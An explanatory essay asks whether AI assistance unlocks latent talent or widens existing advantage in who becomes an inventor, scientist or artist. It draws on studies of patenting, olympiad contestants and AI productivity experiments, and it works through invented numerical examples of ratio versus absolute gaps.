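# Does AI assistance unlock latent talent or amplify existing advantage?

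## What would it mean for AI to narrow or widen the gap in who contributes?

Inventors and scientists come disproportionately from families and countries that have money, good schools and connections. Differences in ability explain only part of this. Jaravel's *Innovation's Unseen Frontier* (2025) reports that among American children who scored in the top tenth on a maths test in third grade, at about age eight, those with parents in the top fifth of earners were more than twice as likely as the rest to become patent holders. Jaravel, an economist, and several colleagues call the people who could have become inventors but didn't "lost Einsteins" and "lost Marie Curies".

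Artificial intelligence (AI) might narrow the gap in who contributes. Chatbots and coding assistants now offer, at little or no cost, explanation, editing, programming and advice that once took a good school or a well-connected family to get. But people who already had those advantages can use the same tools, and may use them better. Experiments so far have had mixed results. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found that an AI assistant closed about three quarters of the gap between more and less educated Argentine adults on a business problem. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that when researchers gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser, the weaker businesses ended up nearly 10% worse off, while the stronger ones may have gained over 15%.

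In *Equalizer or amplifier?*, Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025) compare AI that narrows the gap to a crane and AI that widens it to a hammer. A weak person and a strong one can lift almost the same load with a crane, but with a hammer the stronger person still hits harder, and the difference between them grows. The researchers judged the evidence on AI "fragmentary and inconclusive". One reason is that AI probably works like a crane on some tasks and like a hammer on others. Another is that the word "gap" has several different meanings in the research.

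### Latent talent and the four steps

A person has latent talent if they have, or could develop, the ability to make a valuable contribution but their circumstances have kept it unused. Advantage is a head start from family income, education, country, network or position, and is distinct from ability. According to a summary on the website Faculti, the economist Murat Celik finds that people from richer backgrounds are more likely to become inventors even when they are mediocre, because their families can spend heavily on credentials. A credential is a degree, title, employer's name or track record that others take as a sign of quality.

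Four steps lie between ability and a finished contribution. The first is exposure, meaning contact in childhood or youth with people who invent, research or create. Without it, a person may never think of such a career. The second is skill, meaning enough training and practice to do the work. The third is resources, meaning the money, time and equipment the work needs. The fourth is recognition, meaning that other people take the work seriously enough to fund, publish or buy it, or to hire the person who does it.

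A person needs all four, and evidence on free education and early skill suggests that having one or two is not enough. Finland offers free education from kindergarten to the doctorate, yet Jaravel cites research there that found gaps in who becomes an inventor about as large as the American ones. Free schooling removes much of the cost but doesn't change childhood role models or aspirations. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed teenagers who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Contestants from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than equally talented contestants from rich ones. Some of that gap may reflect a loss of later skill, since contestants still have years of training ahead, but much of their clear talent went unused.

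### Why the steps multiply

In an invented example, two groups of 3,200 people have the same spread of ability. Each person in the advantaged group passes each of the four steps with probability 0.5. The chance of passing all four is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, so 200 people contribute. In the disadvantaged group, each person passes exposure with probability 0.2 and each of the other three steps with probability 0.25. The chance of passing all four is about 0.31%, so 10 people contribute. The two groups' chances differ by a factor of at most 2.5 at any single step, but the advantaged group has 20 times as many contributors because the differences multiply.

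Suppose AI makes skill easier to acquire. In one version, it raises only the disadvantaged group's skill step, from 0.25 to 0.5. In the other, it also raises the advantaged group's, from 0.5 to 0.75.

| Invented example | Advantaged contributors, of 3,200 | Disadvantaged contributors, of 3,200 | Ratio | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 200 | 10 | 20 to 1 | 190 |
| AI lifts the skill step of the disadvantaged only | 200 | 20 | 10 to 1 | 180 |
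| AI lifts the skill step of both | 300 | 20 | 15 to 1 | 280 |

In the middle row, AI has completely closed the gap in skill, but a tenfold gap in contributors remains because the other three steps have not changed. The benefit of AI also depends on those steps. Raising the skill step from 0.25 to 0.5 adds 10 contributors in the disadvantaged group, but it would add 100 in a group that started with the same skill odds and had the advantaged group's odds on everything else.

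This kind of arithmetic appears in Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that when work takes many steps and each has to go well, productivity depends on the workers' skill at each step multiplied together, not added. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to AI and find that automating part of a job can raise the value of the remaining parts, since those are now the bottleneck. They write about tasks within a job, so extending the result to a whole career is an analogy, but a useful one. If AI makes skill widely available, then exposure, resources and recognition decide more of who gets through. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley used similar reasoning to explain why some researchers publish so much more than others.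 *Leaky Pipelines* works through his model and shows that a 50% advantage at each of eight steps multiplies to about 25 times the output.

The multiplication assumes that success at one step does not change the odds at the next, but it often does. Money buys training, and a prize brings in money. AI may also act on more than one step, for instance by sparing a founder the cost of a programmer. If it doubled the disadvantaged group's odds on exposure, skill and resources, and did nothing for anyone else, 80 of them would contribute and the ratio would fall to 2.5 to 1. But if AI doubled only their odds on skill, and employers and editors swamped with AI-written submissions fell back on credentials and so halved the group's odds of recognition, the number of contributors would still be 10.

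### When the gap narrows and widens at once

Between the first and last rows of the table, the ratio falls from 20 to 15 while the absolute gap grows from 190 people to 280. AI therefore narrowed the gap by one measure and widened it by the other. The ratio fell because the disadvantaged group doubled, from 10 contributors to 20, while the advantaged group grew by only half, from 200 to 300. The absolute gap grew because the advantaged group still added 100 people and the disadvantaged group added 10.

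*Measuring health disparities* (Moonesinghe and Beckles, 2015) gives the general rule for disease rates, and the same algebra applies here. When both groups' numbers are rising, a shrinking absolute gap always brings a shrinking ratio, but a growing absolute gap brings a growing ratio only if the larger group also grows by the larger percentage. When both numbers are falling, the absolute gap can shrink while the ratio grows. This happened in Rwanda between 2015 and 2019, when births to adolescents fell among both the poorest and the richest fifth, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) chapter *Interpreting summary measures of health inequality*. WHO advises reporting both measures.

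If the concern is wasted talent, the number of disadvantaged contributors matters more, and it doubled after AI, from 10 to 20. If the concern is who shapes technology and culture, their share of all contributors matters more, and that rose only slightly, from 1 in 21 to 1 in 16.

The same ambiguity affects scores on a single task. Suppose one writer scores 2 out of 10, another scores 4, and an AI tool adds 4 points to each. The weaker writer improves by 200% and the stronger by 100%, and the ratio between their scores falls from 2 to 1.33, but they are still 2 points apart. So when a study reports gains only in percentages, "weaker workers gained most" can mean less than it seems to. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets this out formally. Whether AI does add the same amount to everyone's work is disputed. The paper predicts roughly equal point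 gains on tasks that suit generative AI, and larger gains for abler people on analytical tasks beyond the AI's competence.

### Performance, participation and the top

Nearly all the experiments measure a performance gap, the difference in how well two people do an assigned task. A participation gap is a difference in how many people from each group take up the work and produce something. A gap at the top concerns the few people whose work many others use, cite, fund or remember.

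The gap in how well people perform a task and the gap in who contributes can change separately. A tool could make every employee of a consulting firm equally good at writing reports without changing the mix of people who get into consulting. Participants in an experiment don't have to think of the problem, find the money or get noticed, because the researchers have taken care of all that. They have usually passed several other steps too, since most studies, as Cruces and colleagues point out, take place inside firms and occupations, where hiring has already sorted people by education. Their own study recruited from the general public, but the need for a personal computer still kept out somewhat more of the less educated.

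Participation can likewise grow without much change in who gets the most attention. If AI allowed ten times as many people to record songs, listeners would have no more time to listen, and well-connected musicians might keep most of the audience. Bigoni and colleagues describe a more radical possibility from recent economic theory, in which AI takes over routine knowledge work and a small number of highly creative people concentrate on the questions it cannot yet answer. Influence would then be less equal, even though performance on ordinary tasks would be more equal than ever.

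According to Jaravel, most of the economic gain from opening up careers in innovation would come from bringing in the highest-ability children. Participation below that level also matters, because people tend to work on problems they have encountered. Jaravel's examples include Christopher Gray, the son of a struggling single mother, who created Scholly, an app for finding scholarships.

### How experiments measure who gains

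In a randomised experiment, researchers record each person's baseline performance, perhaps from a test or last month's sales, and then randomly assign who gets the tool. The people with and without it start out alike on average, so researchers can attribute later differences to the tool. To find out who gains most, they compare weak starters who have the tool with weak starters who lack it, and then do the same for strong starters. If the difference is larger among weak starters, the tool has narrowed the performance gap in absolute terms. Researchers need the comparison with people who lack the tool because those who do badly on one test tend to do better on the next simply by having less bad luck. They also need to split people by baseline because an average can hide differences between groups. The Kenyan study detected no average effect on revenue or profit, but it did find a difference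 between strong and weak businesses.

To compare results from tests scored in different units, researchers often divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. On a bell curve, someone one SD below average does better than about 16 people in 100, and Chalkbeat's *What Counts as a Big Effect? (I)* (2009) calculates that a gain of 0.1 SD would move that person past two or three more. In the Argentine experiment, the more educated group led by 0.548 SD without AI and 0.139 SD with it. If scores followed a bell curve, the lead without AI would put the average member of that group ahead of roughly 70 in 100 of the less educated group.

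Whether half an SD is a lot depends on the comparison. In the 1960s the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and many researchers still use those labels. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, objects that effects Cohen would call small are large compared with what most real-world programmes achieve. The median effect in the nearly 750 education trials Kraft examined was 0.1 SD, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank. Gains from AI are often much larger, but the two figures measure different things. Education trials mostly test what pupils can do by themselves afterwards, while AI experiments mostly test what people can do with the tool, and their performance without it may be quite different. The size of an SD also depends on whom the researchers tested. Consultants who passed the same interviews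 differ less from one another than members of the general public do, so the same improvement comes out as more SDs among them.

Most of the experiments used models far weaker than those of late 2026. The Kenyan entrepreneurs had OpenAI's GPT-4 and the Argentine participants had GPT-4.1, both now several generations old. The strongest public models today work as agents, which plan and carry out long chains of steps without a person prompting each one. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Better models may not simply strengthen the effects found so far. Cruces and colleagues cite a 2026 economic model by Benzell and Myers in which the trend in inequality between workers can reverse as AI improves.

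## Who becomes an inventor, scientist or artist, and what stops the others?

The fullest evidence comes from *Who becomes an inventor in America?* (2019), in which Chetty, Bell and colleagues linked the patent records of 1.2 million American inventors to tax records, and so to their parents' incomes. Children whose parents were in the top 1% of earners were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. According to Opportunity Insights, Chetty's research group at Harvard, white children were three times as likely as Black children to become inventors, and only 18% of inventors were women. At the rate that share was rising, parity would take another 118 years.

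*Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023) followed 1.45 million Finns born between 1953 and 1981, of whom 9,844 became inventors. Children of the highest-earning parents were about ten times as likely to invent as children of the poorest. The pattern is much the same in the United States, although the two tenfold figures use slightly different comparison groups. Finland has free education, fairly equal incomes and high social mobility. Its gap makes it harder to believe that expensive colleges and high inequality explain the whole American gap.

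Academic science draws on an even narrower set of families. Morgan, LaBerge and colleagues (2022), in *Socioeconomic Roots of Academic Faculty*, surveyed more than 7,000 professors in the United States and found that they were up to 25 times as likely as other Americans to have a parent with a PhD. The rate was nearly twice as high at prestigious universities and had hardly changed in fifty years. Novosad, Asher and colleagues (2024), in *Access to Opportunity in the Sciences*, used fathers' occupations to estimate the family incomes of Nobel laureates in science. The average laureate grew up near the 90th percentile of the income distribution, compared with the 50th that would be expected if family background made no difference.

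In census records from England and Wales, 16.4% of artists and other creative workers born between 1953 and 1962 came from working-class families, compared with 7.9% in the youngest group (Brook, Miles and colleagues, 2023, *Social Mobility and 'Openness' in Creative Occupations since the 1970s*). The share fell as working-class families themselves became much rarer with the loss of manual jobs. Relative to other children, a working-class child's chance of a creative career was already poor in the 1970s and had barely changed.

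### How much does ability explain?

Chetty and colleagues used maths scores from New York City's public schools to test whether richer children are more likely to become inventors because they are better at the things inventing requires. Differences in third-grade scores account for just under a third of the gap in inventing between high-income children and the rest. Differences in eighth-grade scores, at about age thirteen, account for half. High third-grade scores predicted later inventing only among children from high-income families. Opportunity Insights reports that poor children who scored in the top 5% were no more likely to become inventors than affluent children who scored below average.

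A test score at age eight is an imperfect measure of ability. It already reflects eight years of books, conversation and preschool, so some of what it explains is due to advantage. A single test is also noisy and measures only one kind of talent, so a better measure might explain more. Even so, the scores rule out the idea that talented children become inventors whatever their background.

Finland offers a second measure, because its army tests the IQ of conscripts. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (2017), an earlier paper by the four economists who wrote the Finnish study, used these data and attributed a large role to IQ. Parental income mattered far less once the paper accounted for parents' education and the person's own IQ. In the economists' 2023 paper, men at the very top of the IQ distribution were five to six times as likely to invent as men in the middle. Agarwal and Gaule, citing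 the 2017 paper, call the correlation between IQ and inventing "relatively weak". Both descriptions can be right, because only about 1.2% of Finnish men in the data ever invented anything, so even a fivefold increase leaves the great majority of men with very high IQs without a patent.

The question of latent talent depends more on whether IQ explains why family matters, and in the Finnish data it explains a minority of the effect. Among nearly 422,000 men with test results, Aghion and colleagues estimated how much a highly educated parent raised a son's chance of inventing, then repeated the estimate while holding the son's IQ constant. The effect shrank by between a fifth and just over a third, depending on the method. They used the visuospatial part of the test, in which people complete patterns, because schooling seems to affect it less than the verbal and numerical parts.

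One of their results counts against the idea that disadvantage mainly wastes the talent of the brightest. If it did, having an educated parent should help high-IQ sons most. A simple comparison does show that, but the extra benefit disappears once the researchers account for other differences between educated parents and the rest. On this evidence, a bright child of less educated parents loses about as much, in percentage points, as an ordinary one.

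### Exposure

Chetty and colleagues found that children who moved to an area with many inventors while they were young were more likely to become inventors themselves. Parents who move to such places may be unusually ambitious, so this alone doesn't show that the area made the difference. What the children invented is stronger evidence. Children who grew up in a neighbourhood or family where people patented in a particular class of technology tended to patent in that same class. Adults in Boston who had grown up in Silicon Valley leaned towards computing, while those from Minneapolis, which has many makers of medical devices, leaned towards medical devices. Good schools or ambitious parents might make a child more inventive in general, but neither should push a child towards one technology rather than another.

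The effect also depended on gender. Girls were more likely to invent in a given technology class if they grew up around more women who invented in it, but the number of men inventing in it made no such difference. Chetty and colleagues estimate that if girls met women inventors as often as boys met male inventors, the gender gap in inventing would fall by about half. They conclude that the mechanism is probably narrow, such as a role model or a useful contact. A chatbot can explain a technology to a child, but it is unclear whether it can replace contact with an inventor.

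In the Finnish data, Aghion and colleagues found that the estimates based on mothers' education were larger for sons, and those based on fathers' education were larger for daughters. They take this as evidence against role models within the family, because children who copied the parent of their own sex would show the opposite pattern. But the daughters' estimates are noisy, and having a mother with a master's degree is different from knowing a woman who holds patents. The American study tests contact with inventors directly, so it deserves more weight on this point.

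*Who becomes an inventor in America?* reports that women and disadvantaged young people are as scarce among high-impact inventors, whose patents are cited most, as among inventors generally. If poorer children had to be exceptionally able to become inventors, those who did would be better inventors, on average, than people from rich families, and would be over-represented in the high-impact group. Their scarcity there suggests that lack of exposure keeps people out more or less regardless of talent, including some of the very best.

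The inference isn't conclusive, because disadvantaged inventors might be more able than their peers but lose that advantage later through weaker networks or smaller budgets. The inference is also hard to reconcile with Celik's finding about mediocre inventors from rich families, who would lower the average quality of their group. However, Celik's surname data come from the 1930 American census, and the route into inventing may have changed since then.

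### Skill

Test scores account for more of the income gap in patenting by eighth grade than in third, which suggests that a second loss happens at school. Poor children who score as well as rich ones at age eight fall behind by thirteen, and some of the talent visible at eight never turns into skill. After that, family income seems to matter less. Students from rich and poor families who attend the same college go on to patent at similar rates, so most of the sorting by income happens before college or in who gets into which college. But poor students rarely reach highly selective colleges, and those who do may be abler than their rich classmates. Similar patenting rates could then hide a lasting disadvantage.

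The best evidence on how families pass on skill comes from Finland. Aghion and colleagues showed that most of the link between parental income and inventing fades once they account for parents' education. Only 6% of Finns in the data had a parent with a master's degree, but 19% of male inventors and 24% of female inventors did. This is a correlation, and parents who went to university may have been more able to begin with and passed that ability on to their children.

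To estimate cause and effect, the researchers measured how far each parent's birthplace was from the nearest university in the year the parent turned 19. Finland opened several new universities in these decades, and politics and chance strongly influenced their locations. As a result, some future parents had a university nearby at that age, while similar people did not. Comparing the two groups' children shows the effect of a parent's degree, at least for parents whose decision to attend depended on distance. The researchers also adjusted for the size, education level and prosperity of each parent's home municipality.

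When the researchers used both parents' distances, having at least one parent with a master's degree raised a child's chance of inventing by about 3.3 percentage points, or about five times the average chance of 0.67%. The rise was 4.9 points for sons, on a base of about 1.2%, and 1.6 points for daughters, on a base of 0.16%. The effect was therefore about three times as large for sons in percentage points, but more than twice as large for daughters relative to each group's base.

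These are large effects from a policy that wasn't designed to produce inventors, and they took a generation to appear. But they apply to families in which a parent took a degree because a campus was nearby. Those parents were probably able people held back by cost and distance, so they were latent talent themselves. Aghion and colleagues used a separate model to estimate the average effect across the whole population, which was smaller, at about 1.5 points.

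Schools might directly reduce the influence of family background. Until the 1970s, Finland sorted children into academic and vocational tracks at age 11. Between 1972 and 1977 it introduced comprehensive schools region by region and delayed the sorting until 16. Aghion and colleagues compared people born in 1956–60, who all went through the old system, with people born in 1966–70, who all went through the new one. The table shows the estimated increase, in percentage points, in a person's chance of inventing if a parent has a master's degree.

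| Method | Born 1956–60 | Born 1966–70 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Using mother's distance to a university | 10.0 | 1.2 |
| Using father's distance | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Using both distances | 4.5 | 3.3 |

These results don't support the researchers' reading of them as strong evidence that the reform weakened the effect of parents' education and reduced the number of lost Einsteins. All three distance-based estimates fall, but only the first falls by more than chance would easily produce, and the drop from 4.5 to 3.3 is well inside the margin of error. The simple comparison goes the other way. The younger group also came of age as Nokia was becoming a mobile phone giant, which must have changed who in Finland held patents.

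Their other evidence is that the chance of inventing rose between the two groups across most of the income distribution. The proportional rise was largest for children of middle-income parents, so in relative terms they gained on the richest children and pulled further ahead of the poorest. The reform may well have helped, but the children it helped most were probably not the poorest.

### Resources and recognition

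Patents in one country are weak evidence about people who have exposure and skill but live in the wrong place. The best evidence on them is Agarwal and Gaule's study of the International Mathematical Olympiad, which covers all 4,710 contestants who last competed between 1981 and 2000. About half came from high-income countries and 11% from low-income ones. Everyone in a given year sat the same six problems, so their scores give a comparable measure of teenage ability across more countries than any school test could. Agarwal and Gaule traced each contestant's doctorate, publications and citations in mathematics up to 2015.

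Mathematical Olympiad scores predict later achievement well. Agarwal and Gaule found that each additional point, out of 42, is associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.5% more citations. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten department. The scores therefore help identify people who could advance mathematics, though Agarwal and Gaule don't claim to know how much of a score comes from inborn ability and how much from practice.

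Among contestants with equal scores, those from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations, as already mentioned. Much of the loss seems to come early. A chart published by the American Economic Association shows that, across the range of scores, contestants from rich countries were the most likely to earn a maths doctorate, and that the share fell with each step down in national income. These teenagers had already been exposed to serious mathematics and shown that they could do it. Many probably lacked a funded place at a good university, or a paid research job in mathematics at home. The study doesn't separate these causes.

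Contestants from developing countries were slightly more likely to take a doctorate in another subject, but this came nowhere near making up for the shortfall in mathematicians, according to the researchers quoted in Mother Jones' *Too Much of the World's Math Talent Is Going to Waste*. They couldn't rule out that the missing mathematicians had valuable careers outside research. But they think it more likely that the world is using these people badly, because someone with a rare gift for mathematics is unlikely to have an equally rare gift for banking or engineering.

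The 34% gap is small next to the tenfold gap among American children, and Agarwal and Gaule treat it as a lower bound. Their contestants had already overcome most of what stops a child in a poor country, and people of extreme ability are the most likely to overcome the rest. The data exclude children who would have loved mathematics but never saw an olympiad problem. Agarwal and Gaule roughly calculate that closing even this gap would have raised the whole group's output by 10% in publications and 17% in citations.

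These studies provide less evidence on recognition as a separate step. The research summary *inclusive innovation* lists discrimination, especially in raising finance, among the causes of unequal access to innovation. Patents and citations can't isolate it, because an idea that nobody funded or took seriously usually leaves no record. Gatekeepers rely partly on credentials to decide which ideas to fund or take seriously, and AI may be changing how much weight they give those credentials.

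### How many Einsteins are lost?

In the best-known estimate from this research, Chetty and colleagues calculate that the United States would have about four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from low-income families invented at the same rate as white men from high-income families. The calculation is hypothetical, no policy has produced an increase close to that size, and the estimate rests on assumptions that the data only partly support.

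The first assumption is that all these groups have the same potential. Even if third-grade scores measured only fixed ability and explained a third of every gap, including the gaps by sex and race, that would remove only a third of the extra inventors. The total would be three times today's number instead of four. The loss would still be very large, so differences in early ability do not justify the status quo.

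The benchmark is less certain. White men from rich families may invent at a high rate partly because their families push some of them into it, in which case their rate is above what talent alone would produce. The fourfold figure also doesn't include the loss to medicine or teaching when someone who would have been a good surgeon or teacher becomes an inventor instead.

Innovation also might not rise in proportion to the number of inventors, because they would compete for the same laboratories and investors, and some would have the same ideas. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy programme at the Brookings Institution, reports estimates that GDP per person could be 0.6% to 4.4% higher if women and minorities took a greater part in innovation. This estimate and the fourfold one measure different things for different groups, but comparing them gives a sense of how much smaller the economic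 gain could be than the increase in inventors. A permanent rise of even 1% in GDP per person would still be worth a great deal.

Patents are a poor measure of inventing. Many are worthless, and they don't cover most of science, nearly all art, or the software that people give away. They also cost money, and employers file most of them. Patent counts therefore leave out a mechanic who devises a better tool but never patents it, and include an engineer at a large company who contributes to a minor improvement. If poor people's inventions are less likely to be patented, the gap in patenting exaggerates the gap in inventiveness, though the gap in who profits from inventions or gets credit for them would still be real.

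In the American data, disadvantaged people are just as scarce among inventors of heavily cited patents as among inventors overall, so worthless patents don't explain the gap. The olympiad study doesn't rely on patents and still finds a loss. The claim that many able people never contribute therefore looks secure. The size of the loss is uncertain, probably by a factor of two or more. Calling most of the missing inventors "Einsteins" is an exaggeration, since the typical one would have held a patent or two.

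### Why it matters who innovates

Innovators tend to create products that people like themselves buy, whether the likeness is in sex, age or social class. Einiö, Feng and Jaravel found this in linked data on innovators and consumers in the United States and Finland, which they analyzed in the working paper *Social Push and the Direction of Innovation*. Their paper addresses a gap in the literature that *inclusive innovation* identifies, the effect of unequal access on the direction of innovation. Economists had long treated inventors as interchangeable, considering their number and quality but not their backgrounds.

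If that is right, a shortage of inventors from poor families does harm beyond the missing inventions. New products bring lower prices and more choice to the people who buy them, so when well-off people do most of the inventing, they also get most of the benefit. The three economists included this in a growth model and estimated a large effect on inequality in the cost of living. Such estimates depend heavily on the model, so the finding about who buys what is more reliable.

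Medicine shows the same tendency. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021), in *Who Do We Invent For?*, classified several hundred thousand American biomedical patents by whether they dealt with women's or men's health. All-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to work on women's health. Since few biomedical inventors were women, the researchers concluded that many treatments women needed had never been developed.

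However, a person's background does not fix what they will invent. Einiö, Feng and Jaravel also found that entrepreneurs who had spent time among peers from lower-income families became more likely to make necessities, the everyday goods that poorer households spend most of their money on.

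## Why would a tool help weaker workers more, or stronger ones?

Bigoni and colleagues compare a crane with a hammer. The crane substitutes for strength, because it makes being strong matter less, while the hammer complements strength, because a stronger person gets more out of it. Economists use these terms for any tool and any skill. Lifting takes little except strength, but most intellectual work takes several skills at once, so one tool can substitute for one skill and complement another. The pocket calculator made fast arithmetic matter less and knowing which sum to do matter more. People who knew what to calculate but were slow at it gained from calculators, and people who were merely quick lost their advantage.

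### What computers did

The computer is the nearest precedent for AI, and it seems to have raised the pay of educated workers more than that of others. *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* (Katz, 2025) shows that the pay gap between American college and high school graduates widened between 1980 and about 2015 and has been flat since. Computers raised the demand for educated workers, but Katz attributes only part of the widening to them because the supply of graduates also grew more slowly than before.

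A British study by three members of Bigoni's team, however, separates education from ability. It compares white people born in the UK in 1940–54, who were barely affected by computers, with those born in 1955–69 and 1970–84. Among people with similar scores on cognitive tests, the estimated productivity of graduates rose relative to that of people who stopped at high school. Among people with the same education, the top third of scorers lost part of their productivity lead over the bottom third. On this evidence, computers widened the gap by education and narrowed the gap by ability, both measured as ratios.

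The evidence on latent talent is mixed. The graduates' lead in productivity grew most among high scorers, but the extra lifetime earnings from a degree rose among low scorers and fell among high scorers. Family advantage also has a lot to do with who gets a degree. Bigoni and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on these results. The comparison between generations also reflects other changes in British life, such as the expansion of the universities. It covers only one country, and AI may not have the same effects as computers did.

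### Drafting and judgement

An invented example shows how the same tool can help weaker workers more in some cases and stronger workers more in others. Suppose the value of a piece of work is the worker's drafting skill multiplied by their judgement, meaning their sense of what to attempt, which of the AI's suggestions to use and whether an answer is right. A weak worker who scores 2 on both produces work worth 4, while a strong worker who scores 6 on both produces work worth 36. Both then get an AI tool that can draft but can't judge, and each uses it whenever it drafts better than they do.

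| Invented example (drafting, judgement) | No AI | AI drafts at level 5 | AI drafts at level 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak worker (2, 2) | 4 | 10 | 24 |
| Strong worker (6, 6) | 36 | 36 | 72 |
| Absolute gap, strong minus weak | 32 | 26 | 48 |
| Ratio, strong to weak | 9 | 3.6 | 3 |
| Poor drafter, good judge (2, 6) | 12 | 30 | 72 |
| Good drafter, poor judge (6, 2) | 12 | 12 | 24 |

At level 5 the strong worker ignores the tool and the weak worker more than doubles their output, so both the absolute gap and the ratio between them shrink. The absolute gap is smallest, at 24, when the AI drafts at level 6, the same level as the strong worker. Past that point both workers use the tool, and each further level adds 2 to the weak worker's output and 6 to the strong worker's, because those are their judgement scores. By level 8 the absolute gap is back to its original 32, and it keeps growing.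 The ratio stays at 3, the ratio of their judgement scores.

The last two rows matter more for latent talent. Without AI, the poor drafter with good judgement and the good drafter with poor judgement both produce 12, and nobody could tell them apart from the finished work. With AI at level 5, they produce 30 and 12. At level 12, the worker with good judgement matches the strong worker, while the good drafter only matches the weak one. The tool uncovers talent that weak drafting had hidden, which might belong to a scientist writing in a third language or someone with a good idea for a program who never learned to code.

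How many people have good judgement but can't draft is an empirical question. Judgement comes partly from practice and from watching people who are good at the work. If the schools and families that teach drafting also teach judgement, then most people from poorer backgrounds who are weak in one will be weak in the other, and few people will have good judgement but be unable to draft.

### Why better AI could reverse the trend

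Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, find the same pattern in many of the cases they model, with inequality in output first falling and then rising as the technology improves. The simplest version of their model has two tasks and calculates output as the square root of the product of a worker's two skills. With this formula the reversal comes later. Using the numbers above, the absolute gap would return to its starting size when the AI drafted at about level 15 instead of 8. They measure inequality as the absolute difference in output between workers. In this simplest version, only that difference widens again, while the ratio falls and then stays constant.

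According to Benzell and Myers, whether AI helps weaker or stronger workers more depends on how good the AI is compared with each worker and on whether people who are good at one task tend to be good at the other. The weak and strong workers in the example have positively correlated skills, while the good judge and the good drafter have negatively correlated skills, and for that pair the result depends on which skill the AI supplies. AI can even make a lower performer overtake a higher one. The gap between them then closes and reopens with their ranks reversed, so a study that measured only the spread of scores might show no change.

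Among 1,618 Americans in a long-running survey, the correlation between maths and verbal scores on the SAT, a college entrance test, was 0.61. It was positive in every industry and occupation that Benzell and Myers examined. Their model implies that AI should narrow gaps between workers if people who are good at one skill tend to be good at others, and if AI has been better than the weakest workers but not the best. They suggest that this is why most experiments so far have found narrowing.

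Their own account of hiring complicates that explanation. Firms tend to employ people of similar overall performance. A company that hired only people who produce about 12 would take the good judge and the good drafter, and turn away the weak worker and the strong one. Judging and drafting skill would then be negatively correlated inside the company, even though they are positively correlated in the wider population. Many of the experiments took place inside firms, so scores from the whole population may predict their results poorly. The same tool could narrow the gap among the general public but widen it within a firm.

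The model assumes that the job stays the same and that workers know exactly when the AI is better than they are. It also assumes that everybody uses the tool equally well, which is doubtful given the Kenyan business owners whose results got worse with AI advice. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, instead treat using AI as a skill. They find that when more people have that skill, better AI raises productivity more and affects wage inequality less.

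### Two kinds of judgement

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, assume that tools replace implementation, the skill of carrying something out. They divide judgement into opportunity judgement, the ability to notice that something could be started or improved, and payoff judgement, the ability to know what to do with a result.

In one model, work proceeds in rounds. In each round the worker may spot something worth improving, and the work ends when they spot nothing. Someone with a 50% chance of spotting an improvement each round makes one improvement on average, and someone with an 80% chance makes four. Suppose a tool raises the net value of each improvement from 10 to 15 for both. The first person's average total rises from 10 to 15 and the second's from 40 to 60, so the absolute gap between them grows from 30 to 45 even though the tool adds the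 same value to each improvement.

The tool's effect on implementation works in the opposite direction. In the version of the model that Agrawal and colleagues use to study wages, a worker with half the implementation skill gets twice the boost from the tool. If people differ much more in implementation than in spotting opportunities, this effect dominates at first, so the spread of wages shrinks as tools improve, then grows. If they differ only in judgement, the spread grows from the start. Relative inequality can keep falling for a while after absolute inequality starts to rise.

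Payoff judgement has a less certain effect. A doctor who gets a better diagnosis from AI but can't identify a treatment gains almost nothing from it, so the tool is usually more useful to doctors who can. But people put in less effort when they have a tool, and if their effort drops so much that their results get worse, good payoff judgement no longer makes the tool more valuable.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that computers may already have reached the stage where differences in judgement matter most, while AI may still be at the earlier, equalising stage. The British data fit this only in part. If judgement were much the same as cognitive ability, computers should have widened the gap between high and low scorers, but that gap narrowed. Perhaps people learned the judgement that computers rewarded at university or in the jobs a degree led to, which would make it as much a product of advantage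 as of talent.

All these results depend on people still doing the judging. Agrawal and colleagues even argue that better tools could make full automation less attractive, because someone has to specify a machine's judgement in advance, while a person can adapt. AI agents that plan their own next steps weaken that argument. If the AI in the example both drafted and judged at level 5, the weak worker would produce 25 and the strong worker 36, a gap of only 11. At level 12 on both, everyone would produce 144. Benzell and Myers likewise find that the quickest way to equality is for AI to improve evenly across tasks, though people would still differ in whatever AI couldn't do. In an actual career, much of that difference would be in who thinks of the work in the first place, has the money for it and gets other people to take it seriously.

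### Who gets in, and what they earn

The models so far compare people who do the same job. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that in practice a new lawyer drafts memos while a partner manages clients, so we can learn little about the gap between them from a tool that evens out memo-writing. A tool can also change who is able to do the job.

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) starts from the observation that expertise raises pay and also keeps other people out of the job. The effect of automation therefore depends on whether it removes the hard or the easy part of a job. Accounting clerks in the United States lost their simple bookkeeping to computers and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Stock and inventory clerks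 lost the part of their work that required the most training and kept the counting and stocking. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 occupations.

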